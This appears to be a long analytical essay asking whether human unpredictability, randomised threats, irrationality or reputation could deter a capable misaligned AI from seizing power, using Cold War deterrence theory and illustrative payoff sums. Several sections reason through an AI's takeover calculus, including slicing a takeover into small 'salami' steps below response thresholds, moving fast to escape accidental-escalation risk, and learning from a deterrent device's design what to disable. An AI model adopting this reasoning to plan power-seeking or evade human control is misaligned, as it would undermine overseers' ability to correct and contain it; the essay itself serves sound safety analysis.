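# Can Human Unpredictability Deter a Capable AI from Seeking Power?

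## The question and the deterrence theory behind it

Deterrence means discouraging an opponent from acting by convincing them that the consequences would be too severe, or the chance of success too low, to justify the attempt. Most of the theory comes from the Cold War and concerns states with nuclear weapons. AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, has a version of the same problem. Suppose a capable AI has goals that conflict with human ones and could try to seize power. Would the risk of an erratic human reaction make it less willing to try?

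A hopeful answer appeared in 2015, when the website Edge asked scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. In *Irrational Machines and Humans*, the psychologist Provine (2015) told readers not to fear a clash between humanity and its creations, because humans would win, in part through qualities that people more often blame for humanity's downfall. Provine listed cunning, deception, revenge, suspicion and unpredictability, and wrote that these "befuddle less flexible and imaginative entities".

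The essay is a few paragraphs long and offers no evidence for this. Its claim is also about winning a conflict, whereas deterrence means preventing one, and a confused opponent might well attack first and lose afterwards. Provine also had in mind machines less flexible than people, and the harder case is an AI that plans at least as well as the humans it faces.

### Why an AI might seek power

A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could want power over humans without bearing them any ill will. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the usual argument that power helps with a very wide range of objectives, so an AI that plans ahead has some reason to gain and keep it, whatever its ultimate goals. This reason applies only if the AI has time to use the power it gains. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith gives the example of a coding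 task due in ten minutes, where stealing extra computing power might help in principle but would take too long. An AI whose job is to help a company grow over five years would not face that limit. Even so, an AI can have some reason to seek power without having sufficient reason to do it. Deterrence aims to keep the reason insufficient by making confrontation (an attempt by an AI to remove human control over it, openly or by surprise) a bad way to pursue the AI's goals, without changing the goals themselves.

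### Punishment, denial, credibility and assurance

*The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research* (Freedman, 2021) defines deterrence as A convincing B that the likely losses from some step will exceed the gains. A can do this in two ways.

Deterrence by punishment threatens to penalize B if B acts. A library's late fee, for example, charges a borrower for keeping a book too long but doesn't prevent it. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, compares it to securing a car. If there is a camera nearby and nothing valuable on the seat, a thief will probably look for an easier target. Against an AI, denial would mean security good enough to defeat a takeover, and punishment would mean that humans could still damage the AI for having tried. Mazarr, a RAND analyst writing in the same volume as Freedman, says most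 classic studies rate denial as more reliable because an aggressor can always hope that the defender will flinch from punishing.

That hope is a doubt about credibility, the degree to which the threatened party believes the threatener would carry out the threat. An hour into the drive to the seaside, a parent's threat to turn the car round has little credibility because the children know the parent wants the holiday too. In deterrence theory, unpredictability is a remedy for low credibility. A threat that would hurt the threatener too much to carry out for certain may still work if the threatener leaves it partly to chance, as the economist Thomas Schelling proposed, or seems irrational enough to go through with it.

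Threats also need assurance, meaning that the target must believe it will not be punished if it complies. The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* phrases this promise as "if you comply, I will not harm you". If a library fined every borrower, even those who returned their books on time, the fines would give nobody a reason to be punctual.

### Comply or attempt

A threat works on an AI when complying is worth more to it than attempting to take control. In Carlsmith's 2025 essay, the value of an attempt depends on how likely it is to succeed, how much the AI values the power it would gain, and how much it dislikes failing and what it would have to do on the way. The AI weighs this against its satisfaction with the best option that involves no power grab. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and thinks the odds of getting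 away with it are about even. If she succeeds, she gets $10 million and a life on the run under another name, and if she fails, she may face the police. Whether she steals depends on all of this and on how much she likes her job.

Write C for the value of complying, p for the AI's estimate of its chance of success, S for the value of success (less anything it dislikes doing on the way) and F for the value of failure. If the AI goes by average value, the threat works when

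C > pS + (1 − p)F

In this example, whose numbers are illustrative and come from no published model, the AI values full control at 100, complying at 60 and destruction at 0. If an attempt to take control has a 70% chance of success and failure means destruction, the attempt is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70, which is more than 60, so the AI tries. Deterrence by denial lowers the chance of success. If better security cut it to 50%, an attempt would be worth 50 and the AI would comply.

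Now suppose the chance of success is 70% again, but humans who have lost control might still lash out, say by wrecking the power stations and chip factories the AI depends on. The AI puts the chance of this at 25%, and it would cut the value of victory from 100 to 20. Victory is then worth 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 80 on average, and the attempt is worth 0.7 × 80 = 56, so the AI narrowly chooses to comply. Any chance of retaliation above about 18% would have been enough to deter it. In this simplest version of the hopeful case, humans can deter the AI even if they are unlikely to retaliate, provided the damage would be bad enough.

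The same sum suggests when deterrence would fail. An AI with a 99% chance of success, facing humans who could not hurt it afterwards, compares 99 with 60, and the humans' temper makes no difference. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) argues that much of the classic writing on AI risk relies on a similar assumption, that the AI could take over very easily and by many different routes. Without that assumption, the AI's trade-offs become much more complicated. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI would have such an advantage if capabilities rose very fast, but far from obvious, because it would arrive in a world already full of slightly weaker AIs, some of them working to contain it.

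### Four things called unpredictability

People use the one word for at least four different things, and they do not have the same effect on the sum above.

Humans could deliberately randomise their response to a takeover attempt. They might announce the probability that an attempt will trigger retaliation, and leave the decision to a mechanism that nobody can overrule. An AI could understand this policy completely, without knowing the outcome in advance, and still decide that an attempt isn't worth the risk.

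Deterrence can also rely on irrationality, because people take revenge even when it gains them nothing. A leader may pretend to be willing to do this, which is the idea behind the "madman theory" of foreign policy. This kind of deterrence comes closest to what Provine had in mind. Its effect depends on whether the AI believes people would act out of rage, and on what it thinks would provoke them.

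Humanity also has no single decision-maker. AI companies, governments, military commands and private saboteurs could each act on their own judgement, so their combined behaviour could be erratic even if each were sane and consistent. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) describes how a government that faces several coercers, each with its own interests and means of punishment, worries that giving in to one will not protect it from another. During the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, Israel was an adversary outside the negotiations that could have spoiled an agreement. On Pauly's account, Tehran agreed to negotiate only after Israel could no longer make a credible threat, which is the opposite of what one would expect if threats alone were enough to bring it to negotiate.

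Finally, the AI may not know how humans will respond, even if they follow a fixed rule. This matters because, as Freedman points out, a threat's effect depends as much on how the target perceives it as on what the threatener intends. But the AI could overestimate or underestimate human anger, and an AI that underestimates it is more likely to attack than one that judges it correctly. This ignorance also shrinks as the AI gets better at modelling people, whereas any true randomness in their behaviour would remain.

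Freedman's general view of deterrence gives little support to any of these. He holds that deterrence works best when the red lines and the consequences of crossing them are clearly communicated, and less well as doubts grow about where the lines are or whether any response will come. Yet he also describes "existential deterrence", the view that nuclear weapons restrained both sides in the Cold War because nobody could rule out their use once a major war had begun, even if every leader was desperate to avoid it. The two claims are compatible because in Europe the line was well known and the worst case was catastrophic, so considerable doubt about the response did little to weaken deterrence. Doubt about the line itself is more damaging, because a party that doesn't know what will provoke an attack can't be sure of avoiding one.

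### Conditional and unconditional risk

A conditional risk is a risk of human attack or shutdown that the AI faces only if it acts against humans, as in the worked example. An unconditional risk is one it faces even while it complies. For example, a nervous government might bomb its data centre, or its developer might shut it down over a false alarm.

If a complying AI in the example faces a 10% chance of being destroyed anyway, complying is worth 0.9 × 60 = 54. Attempting is still worth 56, assuming that the attempt comes before any such attack. The AI now tries, even though the retaliation it expects is as severe and as likely as before. If humans instead attack with the same probability r whatever the AI does, complying is worth 60 − 60r and attempting is worth 70 − 56r, so attempting is better at every value of r. Erratic violence deters the AI only to the extent that the AI can avoid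 it by complying.

Scholars of coercion have made this point about states. Defense Priorities, a foreign-policy think tank, cites Schelling for the observation that an unconditional threat gives its target no reason to comply. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that coercion needs both credible threats and credible assurances, and that the credibility of assurances depends on power and a reputation for restraint. A party known for unpredictable fury will have trouble earning that reputation. Whatever a coercer does to make its threat more credible tends to make its promise of restraint less credible, a general problem that Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. If the dilemma applies to AI, human unpredictability both strengthens and weakens deterrence, and the question is which effect is larger.

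Pauly's evidence comes from four countries under pressure to give up nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq destroyed its programme after the Gulf War and admitted inspectors, but its leaders came to believe that compliance would never get the sanctions lifted. Saddam Hussein told advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and chose defiance. In Libya, the invasion of Iraq made Western threats more credible than ever, and Muammar Qaddafi responded by demanding assurances. Iran in 2003 fits his argument less neatly, because it scaled back its weapons work under severe military threat although nobody had tried to assure it. However, the concession was partial and the programme moved underground. Pauly concludes that assurance need not be perfect, since targets will accept a larger risk of undeserved punishment to escape a worse punishment.

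These are governments, and each was told to give up something it already had or was building. Mazarr calls this compellence, forcing an actor to do something, and distinguishes it from deterrence, which only requires the actor to refrain from acting. Pauly's figures for how often American threats have worked (18% to 31%, depending on the count) are therefore a poor guide to how often an AI would yield, though the logic of the choice applies better to an AI.

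It also distinguishes between the four kinds of unpredictability. Humans can tie a randomised policy to a definite trigger, at least if the AI can trust them to recognise the trigger correctly. Irrational anger may or may not depend on provocation. Uncoordinated actors are probably the worst of the four in this respect, because nobody can promise restraint on behalf of all of them. The effect of ignorance depends on whether the AI is unsure what humans would do after an attack or what they will do whether or not there is one.

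### What has been written

Very little published work addresses this exact question, and the most direct statements are short and mostly negative. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) holds that a powerful rogue AI "cannot be coerced by the promise of retaliation", because it is unlikely to share the incentives that deterrence relies on. The same passage describes this AI as self-preserving, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion, since an agent that wants to survive has something to lose. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (2021) makes the milder claim that deterrence is insufficient on its own, and predicts that a superintelligence would respond to any human ability to kill it by putting itself out of reach.

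Two formal treatments come closer to the structure of the problem. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in the law article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by disabling the other even though both would be better off at peace. They propose a kind of assurance, which is to give AIs legal rights to hold property and make contracts. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that faces an unconditional risk of shutdown in every period in which it complies, and assumes that any takeover succeeds.

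Writers on AI policy usually use "deterrence" to mean something other than deterring an AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which governments deter one another from seeking AI dominance by being ready to disable a rival's project.

The rest has to come from nuclear strategy, research on coercion, and the theory of war as a failure of bargaining, which *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) draws on. There are also experiments with AI systems, such as *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), which ran language models through simulated nuclear crises. In these simulations, Google's Gemini described its own reputation for unpredictability as "a strategic asset".

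## Randomised threats

If humans threatened to wreck the power stations and chip factories that an AI depends on, they would be threatening infrastructure they also need. Once the AI had acted, carrying out the threat would only add a second disaster to the first, so the AI would have good reason to expect humans to hold back. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) proposes a way round this problem, the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which the threatener only starts something that might end in disaster.

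Schelling illustrates randomised threats with two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, nobody believes it, because drowning is much worse than rowing. Starting to rock the boat is more persuasive, because it carries only a small chance of drowning. A stubborn person might accept that chance to get their way, and the other passenger may well find it too high.

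Part of the risk has to lie outside the threatener's control. If a government says it "may" retaliate but keeps the decision for itself, its opponent can guess which option it will prefer when the time comes. Schelling imagined a box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, a certain result starts a total war, and the owner cannot stop the box until the opponent complies. The owner only has to decide whether to start the box, and a sane person might do that, without pretending to be mad, if the odds of war were low enough.

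Schelling thought that governments face similar risks even without such boxes. False alarms, misread orders and officers acting on delegated authority can start a war that no leader chose, and the chance of this rises in a crisis. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he argued that a main effect of a limited war, and perhaps a main reason to fight one, is to raise the risk of a larger war. Brinkmanship means deliberately creating a shared risk of disaster to make an opponent back down. Schelling pictured the brink as a slope that gets steeper, where people can slip despite trying not to.

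The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the standard case. The United States blockaded Cuba to make the Soviet Union withdraw nuclear missiles. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, report that the Soviet leadership decided at the start not to let the crisis lead to war. The danger still grew, as American surveillance found battlefield nuclear weapons on the island, air defences shot down an American spy plane, and forces on both sides behaved less cautiously than their leaders would have liked. In the 2019 version of their paper, Dixit and colleagues argue that both sides lost control of the risk. This supports Schelling's claim that two governments can face a real risk of a war neither wants, but it gives less reason to think that leaders can hold that risk at a level they choose.

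Pauly and McDermott argue in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* that somebody still has to decide to use nuclear weapons, and that human emotions can bring chance into the bargaining in ways a cost-benefit calculation would not predict. If so, an AI facing a human crisis team would have to estimate people's states of mind rather than the odds set by a machine. An automatic device would avoid this objection because its outcome would not depend on anyone's mood.

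### The range of workable risks

A risk of disaster can be too large for humans to run or too small to deter the AI. For example, an AI might refuse to hand back control of some servers. Humans lose 10 if they let it keep the servers and 100 in a disaster (these figures are again illustrative). If creating a risk r of disaster would make the AI back down, humans do better to create it than to give in as long as 100r is less than 10. They can therefore credibly threaten any risk below 10%.

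The AI gains 5 by defying humans and loses 200 in a disaster. If r is the risk of disaster, defiance is worth 5 − 200r to the AI on average, which is negative when r exceeds 2.5%. Risks between 2.5% and 10% are both believable and enough to deter the AI. At a 5% risk, for instance, humans lose 5 on average, which is better than losing 10, and the AI loses 5 on average by defying them.

Now suppose the servers are worth 50 to the AI. Only a risk above 25% would deter it, and humans won't go beyond 10%. If they announced a 30% risk, the AI wouldn't believe them, because it would know that they would rather lose 10 than face an average loss of 30. Randomising makes a threat believable by making it smaller, and here the smaller threat is too weak to deter the AI.

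A workable range exists whenever the human stake, divided by what humans lose in a disaster, is larger than the AI's gain divided by what the AI loses. If the disaster became twice as bad for both sides, the highest risk humans would accept would fall to 5% and the lowest risk that would deter the AI would fall to 1.25%, so the change would neither create nor remove a workable range. A worse disaster helps humans only if the AI's loss grows by a larger factor than theirs.

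Within the range, humans should pick a risk near the bottom. Dixit and colleagues explain that threats can fail and the disaster can happen by accident, so it is better to use the smallest threat that works. Size would hardly matter if threats always worked, because nobody has to carry out a successful threat. Suppose humans think it equally likely that the AI with the gain of 5 is as described or that no threat would deter it. If they commit themselves to certain disaster, they lose 50 on average, which is far worse than giving up the servers. If they commit themselves to a 5% risk, they lose nothing if the AI is as described. If it can't be deterred, they have a 5% chance of losing 100 and a 95% chance of losing 10. The average loss over the two cases is 7.25, which is less than the 10 they would lose by giving up the servers. The threat is worth making as long as the risk is below about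 11%.

### Powell's contests of resolve

In this example the humans set a risk and the AI reacts to it. In a longer confrontation each side can raise the risk in turn, hoping the other will back down first. The political scientist Robert Powell modelled this in a series of formal games in the late 1980s.

In the version in Powell's 1990 book, a challenger either accepts the status quo or disputes it. If the challenger disputes it, the defender can give in or take a step towards the brink, and then the challenger faces the same choice. *The dynamics of nuclear brinkmanship*, a chapter of the book, describes a contest in which no state ever threatens to bring about the disaster deliberately. Each step only adds to the risk that events will get out of hand, and eventually one side finds the risk too high and withdraws. To keep the mathematics manageable, Powell limited each side to two steps,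 after which the defender submits.

The outcome depends on each side's resolve, meaning the largest risk it would run if it knew that doing so would make the other side quit. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, gives a formula for it. Let w be the value of prevailing, s the cost of submitting and d the cost of disaster. Running a risk r in order to prevail is worth w(1 − r) − dr, and submitting is worth −s. The two are equal when r reaches

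R = (w + s) / (w + d)

For the humans in the example, w is 0, s is 10 and d is 100, so their resolve is 10%. For an AI that gains 5, w is 5, s is 0 and d is 200, so its resolve is 2.4%. If the AI gains 50 instead, its resolve is 20%. The earlier sums gave 2.5% and 25% because in them the AI kept its gain even in a disaster. A workable range exists when the humans' resolve is higher than the AI's.

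If both sides know each other's resolve, the less resolved side backs down without a contest. The AI with a resolve of 2.4% knows that humans would always go further, so it never starts. Humans give in at once to the AI with a resolve of 20%. Powell compares brinkmanship to an auction in which the loser has to pay as well as the winner, so a bidder who is sure to lose should not bid.

Crises happen when the sides are unsure who has more resolve, and this uncertainty makes bluffing possible. An AI's defiance is evidence of high resolve, so humans may give in even when they would have held out longer than the AI. An AI with little resolve can exploit this by defying them too. Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, finds that the more resolute side may lose, that extra resolve can make a side less likely to prevail, and that correcting misperceptions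 may make a crisis more dangerous. *Stability and longer brinkmanship crises*, the next chapter of the 1990 book, removes the limit on the number of steps. Each side then generally becomes less likely to escalate as the crisis goes on, and more convinced that its opponent is resolute. If neither side is resolute, both beliefs become less accurate.

The stranger of these findings does not deserve much weight, because more resolute sides do hold out longer in the 2003 version, where each side chooses how far to let the risk rise. In every version, uncertainty about resolve produces crises. This matters for humans and AIs because neither has any record of past crises from which to judge the other's resolve.

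The 2003 version also shows how much uncertainty reduces the risks that people will run. Powell takes a case in which each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less. A side whose own resolve is 10% then runs a risk of only about 1.5%, because holding on longer would make the other side only somewhat more likely to quit first and would raise the chance of disaster. With the example's figures in the same formula, humans would quit when the risk reached about 2.5%, the AI that gains 5 at about 0.3%, and the AI that gains 50 at about 8%. The same sides win as before, but a human threat to run a 9% risk over a stake of 10 is much less believable than it was under the simple calculation.

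Powell built this version to study American missile defences, and the problem he found could also arise with AI. A defence that reduces the damage from a disaster raises its owner's resolve. If an AI could protect four-fifths of what it stood to lose, it would lose 40 in a disaster instead of 200. Its resolve for a gain of 5 would then be 5/45, or 11%, which is higher than the humans' 10%. In Powell's model, a partly effective defence makes war more likely because it leaves the two sides less sure which of them is more resolute, and the danger falls back only when the defence is almost flawless.

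### When everything is at stake, and when only a slice is

Humans are in a much stronger position if the AI tries to take full control. Suppose submitting would mean a loss of 90 for them and the disaster would still mean a loss of 100. They would now accept a risk of disaster of up to 90%. An AI that valued full control at 50 would have a resolve of 20%, and one that valued it at 100 would have a resolve of only 33%. Humans could therefore deter either AI by threatening a risk between 33% and 90%.

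Powell reaches a similar conclusion about small nuclear states. A government fighting for its survival will usually run larger risks than the United States would run to overthrow it, so nuclear weapons should protect even a weak regime. In his 1988 model, crises are also less likely over severe conflicts of interest than over lesser ones. This is probably the best argument that the threat of human desperation could restrain an AI. It assumes that humans could still create the risk once the AI's attempt had begun, and that the AI was not also fighting for its own survival. An AI that expected humans to destroy it if it submitted would have a large s and therefore high resolve.

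The problem with randomised threats is that an AI does not have to ask for everything at once. Schelling used the name "salami tactics" for advancing in steps too small to provoke the threatened response. Dixit and colleagues use the idea to explain a weakness in President Kennedy's blockade of Cuba, which had no firm deadline, so the Soviet Union could stall. Kennedy recognised this weakness on the day he announced the blockade, saying, "I don't think we're gonna be better off if they're just sitting there."

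Suppose the AI slices the takeover into twenty equal steps. Humans lose 4.5 and the AI gains 2.5 at each step, for the same totals of 90 and 50. If the mildest response available to humans carries a 10% risk of disaster, responding to any single step means accepting an expected loss of 10 to prevent a loss of 4.5, so humans do better by not responding. The AI therefore takes all twenty steps, even though humans would have accepted a risk of up to 90% to prevent the whole takeover.

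This failure happened because the human response was too coarse. Small stakes alone did not cause it, because the AI's gain from each step shrank along with the human loss. A 2% risk would have been believable, since humans would lose 2 on average to save 4.5. It would also have been enough to deter the AI, which would lose 4 on average for a gain of 2.5. Schelling similarly described the Western forces in Europe as a graduated series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, with the odds of a general war rising as the enemy moved from one to the next.

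Even finely graded threats could fail if the AI looked further ahead than the humans. An AI that sees a few extra servers as progress towards full control might value that step at 15, and only a risk above 7.5% would then deter it. Humans who judge the step on its own would run a risk of no more than 4.5%. They could justify the higher risk if they also treated the step as the start of a move towards full control. Kennedy reasoned this way about Cuba, fearing that the Soviets would use missiles left there to force the Western powers out of Berlin. It would be harder to convince an AI that humans were ready to risk disaster over a few servers, especially if it had already taken several such steps and nothing had happened.

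Two later models have different implications for how an AI would act under this pressure. Powell adds military strength to a model of brinkmanship and finds that a challenger uses less force the more likely the defender is to have the greater resolve, which suggests that an AI would move in thin slices. In Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025), by contrast, the risk of accidental disaster builds up for as long as the fighting lasts, so a challenger has a reason to finish quickly. Schram reads the Soviet Union's crushing of the Hungarian uprising in 1956 as an example.

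In Schram's formula, disaster arrives at a rate n and ordinary victory or defeat at a rate α/[p(1 − p)], where p is the defender's chance of winning. Evenly matched opponents therefore fight longest. With illustrative values of 0.2 for n and 1 for α, an even fight has a 4.8% chance of ending in disaster. If humans have only a 5% chance of winning, the fight ends much sooner, and the chance of disaster falls to 0.9%. An AI that gained 5 by winning would find the first risk too high and the second acceptable. An AI with a large advantage would therefore escape most of the danger meant to deter it, without having to disarm anything.

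Schram also finds that raising the shared risk can make deterrence fail more often. The extra risk makes a conflict worse for both the challenger and the defender, so the defender may become unwilling to respond at all.

### What the threat requires of humans and of the AI

A randomised threat works only if the AI knows about the risk, the risk rises when the AI defies humans, and the risk ends when the AI complies.

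Announcing a number is not enough to tell an opponent about a risk. Schelling pointed out that a government cannot simply declare itself 2% ready for war yesterday and 7% ready today; it has to do something that visibly makes the situation harder to control. An AI might be easier to convince than a foreign government. Humans could let it inspect the design of an automatic device and check the odds for itself. The drawback is that an AI that knows how the device works also knows what it would have to disable. Schelling noticed the same dilemma with weapons, where proving that one works can help the enemy to defend against it. Humans could perhaps publish the odds and keep the location secret. (Random inspections use chance for a different purpose, which is to stop the AI from predicting when humans will look.)

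The AI would also have to judge the risk to be as serious as humans intended. Seibt (2026), a US Army strategist writing for the Army War College's *War Room*, applies Schelling's idea to Taiwan, where China's determination appears to be growing while America's ability and desire to defend the island are in doubt. Seibt suggests that the chance of a local war escalating, perhaps to the use of nuclear weapons, could deter China even if it expected to win the local war. But the threat would not deter Chinese leaders who felt confident that they could control escalation or win quickly. Seibt calls relying on this threat "deeply unsatisfying" and ultimately unsustainable.

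As the servers example shows, a randomised threat may also be believable but too small to deter. Nuclear war would be terrible for the United States as well as China, so Washington would accept only a limited risk of it over Taiwan. If China cares much more about the island, that risk may not be enough to deter it. Seibt also mentions analysts who think China could use the same tactic, threatening the American homeland to make Washington back down. Powell's models don't restrict brinkmanship to the defender, and a capable AI could use it too.

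The risk must also rise if the AI defies the threat, because a risk it faces either way gives it no reason to comply. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two developers racing to build artificial general intelligence, where a catastrophe would ruin both, whichever one caused it. The same loss appears in the payoffs for waiting and for deploying, so it cancels out, and making the catastrophe worse doesn't slow the race. The same reasoning applies to an AI whose risk is the same whether or not it complies.

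Humans would also have to notice the defiance. If they detect only half of all encroachments, a 4% threat amounts to a 2% risk, which is too low to deter even the AI that gains 5. If several AI systems share the same infrastructure, one system's defiance could also bring disaster on the others, which could do nothing to reduce that risk.

Ending the risk promptly may be the hardest part. Schelling describes a driver who speeds up dangerously to make an armed hitchhiker throw his gun out of the window. Even if the hitchhiker wants to obey, the car may crash before he can understand and act. With an AI, humans would cause most of the delay. The AI might give the servers back in seconds, but humans could need weeks to check that it had not kept copies of itself elsewhere. If the risk were 1% a week, three weeks of checking would add about 3%, and an AI that expected this would have less reason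 to comply. An AI also could not end the risk by complying if it had done something irreversible, such as releasing copies it no longer controlled.

These delays matter most when humans are trying to make an AI give something back. A device that starts only if the AI defies them avoids this problem, but it would still have to tell defiance from innocent behaviour. Schelling warned about this risk with watchdogs, which sometimes bite people who are not trespassing.

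## Irrationality as a source of credible threats

Sane people can only make a randomised threat as large as the risk they would really accept. In the servers example that limit was 10%, which was too low to deter an AI that stood to gain 50.

Humans who seemed less sane might do better. Strategic irrationality is real or feigned irrationality that makes an otherwise unbelievable threat believable. If the AI believed that the humans' leader counted the disaster as a loss of 30 instead of 100, it would expect the leader to run a risk of up to 33%, enough to deter even that AI. If it believed that the leader might lash out in a rage without weighing the consequences, the calculation that limits sane people would no longer apply.

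### Ellsberg, Schelling and Kahn

Daniel Ellsberg, the analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, gave the fullest early account of the idea in public lectures in Boston in March 1959. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the printed version of one lecture, describes a game in which a victim chooses whether to resist or comply and a threatener chooses whether to accept the result or punish. Punishing usually leaves the threatener worse off too, so a threat is implausible from the start.

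In another lecture, "The Political Uses of Madness", Ellsberg argued that a blackmailer who threatens a very costly war is more likely to succeed if he is "convincingly mad". In *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, the political scientist McManus (2019) finds two kinds of madness in the lecture. The blackmailer may be unpredictable, so that the victim sees at least a 1% chance of his taking any given action, or he may be quite consistent but have strange values, such as complete indifference to the costs of war.

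Unpredictability deters an opponent who will tolerate only a very small risk. Even the AI that gains 5 from the servers would accept a 1% risk, since its limit is 2.5%. Somebody who is 1% likely to do anything at all is also 1% likely to attack an AI that has complied. Indifference to consequences can deter a much more determined opponent because the threat is then nearly certain to be carried out.

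Schelling made a similar case in *Arms and Influence*, with examples such as mental patients who get what they want by threatening to harm themselves. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn used the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In *On Escalation* (1965), Kahn imagined a driver who arrives visibly drunk, puts on dark glasses and throws the steering wheel out of the window. This works if the other driver is watching, but backfires if the other driver isn't watching or does the same.

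These writers did not always mean the same thing by irrationality. Campbell-Seremetis (2020), in *Fanatics, Fools, and Madmen*, points out that Schelling gave the subject about eight pages and moved between erratic behaviour, emotional decisions, insatiable aggression and a puppy that cannot understand speech. The puppy's irrationality protects it from verbal coercion but does not make its own threats more believable. Schelling claimed both benefits for a leader who seems mad.

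Ellsberg did not recommend the strategy. He later told McManus that he had meant it as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave.

### Anger that nobody has to fake

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that ordinary emotions can make threats credible without any pretence. In one example, Smith wants to steal Jones's $200 briefcase. Jones could get it back by pressing charges, but the day in court would cost him $300 in lost earnings. Smith has no reason to fear charges if he expects Jones to be sensible, but he will leave the briefcase alone if he knows that Jones has a temper and would give up the $300 just to see Smith punished. Jones benefits from his temper as long as he rarely has to act on it.

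For this to work, other people must be able to tell who really has a temper, since anyone could claim to have one. Frank thought they can, partly from reputation and partly from facial expressions and other physical signs that are hard to fake. McManus describes a formal model by Little and Zeitzoff that gives the idea an evolutionary basis. In their model, "irrationally tough" types reject low offers even when fighting would leave them worse off. Evolution may favour these types because other players learn to offer them more.

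The anger Frank describes depends on what the other person does, unlike the madness of someone who might do anything. Jones gets angry because Smith robbed him, so Smith can avoid the anger by not stealing.

### How a small doubt can deter for a long time

A threatener may not need to convince anyone that he is irrational. Sometimes it is enough that others cannot rule it out.

The game theorist Reinhard Selten posed the puzzle behind this result in 1978. A chain store has branches in twenty towns, and in each town a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The chain can start a price war, which hurts both sides, or share the market. In the last town it has no later rivals to deter, so it will share. The rival in the nineteenth town can work this out, so it knows that a price war there would deter nobody. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first, so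 every rival enters and the chain never fights. Selten accepted the logic but thought that a real chain would do better by fighting early.

Two papers from 1982 resolved the puzzle: *Reputation and Imperfect Information* by David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. They showed that if rivals think there is a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars, an ordinary chain has a reason to act as if it did.

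Suppose 100 AI systems, one after another, each get a single chance to take something from humans, and each sees what happened to the ones before it. An AI gains 1 if humans give way and loses 1 if they retaliate, so it tries only if it thinks retaliation is less than 50% likely. Humans are either vengeful, in which case they always retaliate, or calm. Retaliation costs calm humans something, though less than they would gain from an undisturbed round. The AIs think there is a 1% chance that humans are vengeful. (These figures are illustrative, and the structure is Kreps and Wilson's.)

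In the last round, calm humans give way because they have no reputation left to protect. The last AI therefore holds back only if it thinks humans are at least 50% likely to be vengeful.

In the second-last round, a 25% belief that humans are vengeful is enough to deter the AI. Calm humans want to pass as vengeful so that the last AI doesn't challenge them. If they always retaliated, the last AI would learn nothing from retaliation and would challenge them anyway. If they never did, a single act of retaliation would convince everybody that they were vengeful, so they would gain by bluffing. They end up bluffing a third of the time. Humans therefore retaliate against half of all challenges, 25% because they are vengeful and 25% because they are calm but bluffing. An AI that sees retaliation thinks humans are equally likely to be vengeful or calm, which is just enough to deter the last AI.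 The AI in the second-last round faces a 50% chance of retaliation, so it has nothing to gain from a challenge.

The chance of vengefulness that AIs must believe in to be deterred halves with each extra round still to come, to 12.5%, then 6.25% and so on. With seven rounds left it is 0.8%, below the 1% chance that the AIs give to humans being vengeful. The first 94 AIs therefore leave humans alone, even though there is a 99% chance that humans are calm and would rather not fight. If the AIs put the chance of vengefulness at only 0.1%, the first 91 would still hold back.

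This result is the best theoretical support for the idea that a little human irrationality could do a lot to deter an AI. The same effect could also help counter the salami tactics described above, since humans who would not fight over one slice for its own sake might fight over it to protect their reputation.

But the effect has several weak points. If humans give way once, everyone knows that they are calm, and the effect is gone for good. It also weakens when the prize is larger. If each AI gained 9 by succeeding and still lost 1 to retaliation, a 1% doubt would protect humans for the first 57 rounds instead of 94. Finally, the example assumes a different AI in each round. Kreps and Wilson considered a single challenger who returns every round and may be tough too. That contest becomes a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping that the other will quit.

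The most serious weakness is that a successful takeover would be the last round. Calm humans retaliate early in the game to protect later rounds, and after a takeover there are none. An AI that skips the small encroachments and goes straight for control risks retaliation only if humans really are vengeful, which has a 1% chance in the example, or if they would fight because they had so much to lose.

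### The nuclear alert of October 1969

Richard Nixon named the madman theory. According to his aide H. R. Haldeman, Nixon said in 1968 that he wanted North Vietnam to believe he "might do anything to stop the war". His staff would spread the word that nobody could restrain him when he was angry. Nixon, who had been Eisenhower's vice president, believed that nuclear threats against China had ended the Korean War. The National Security Archive (2023) reports that State Department officials who checked this story in 1965 found only vague signals. It judges that other considerations mattered far more to Mao.

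Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, spent much of 1969 trying to frighten North Vietnam and its Soviet backers. The navy practised laying mines to suggest that it was about to close the port of Haiphong. Nixon warned Hanoi through an intermediary that he would resort to "any means necessary" if there was no settlement by 1 November. The White House also prepared a real campaign of mining and bombing, and one planning report included options for using tactical nuclear weapons. In October, Nixon dropped the campaign because he was worried about how antiwar demonstrators would react, and ordered a secret nuclear alert instead.

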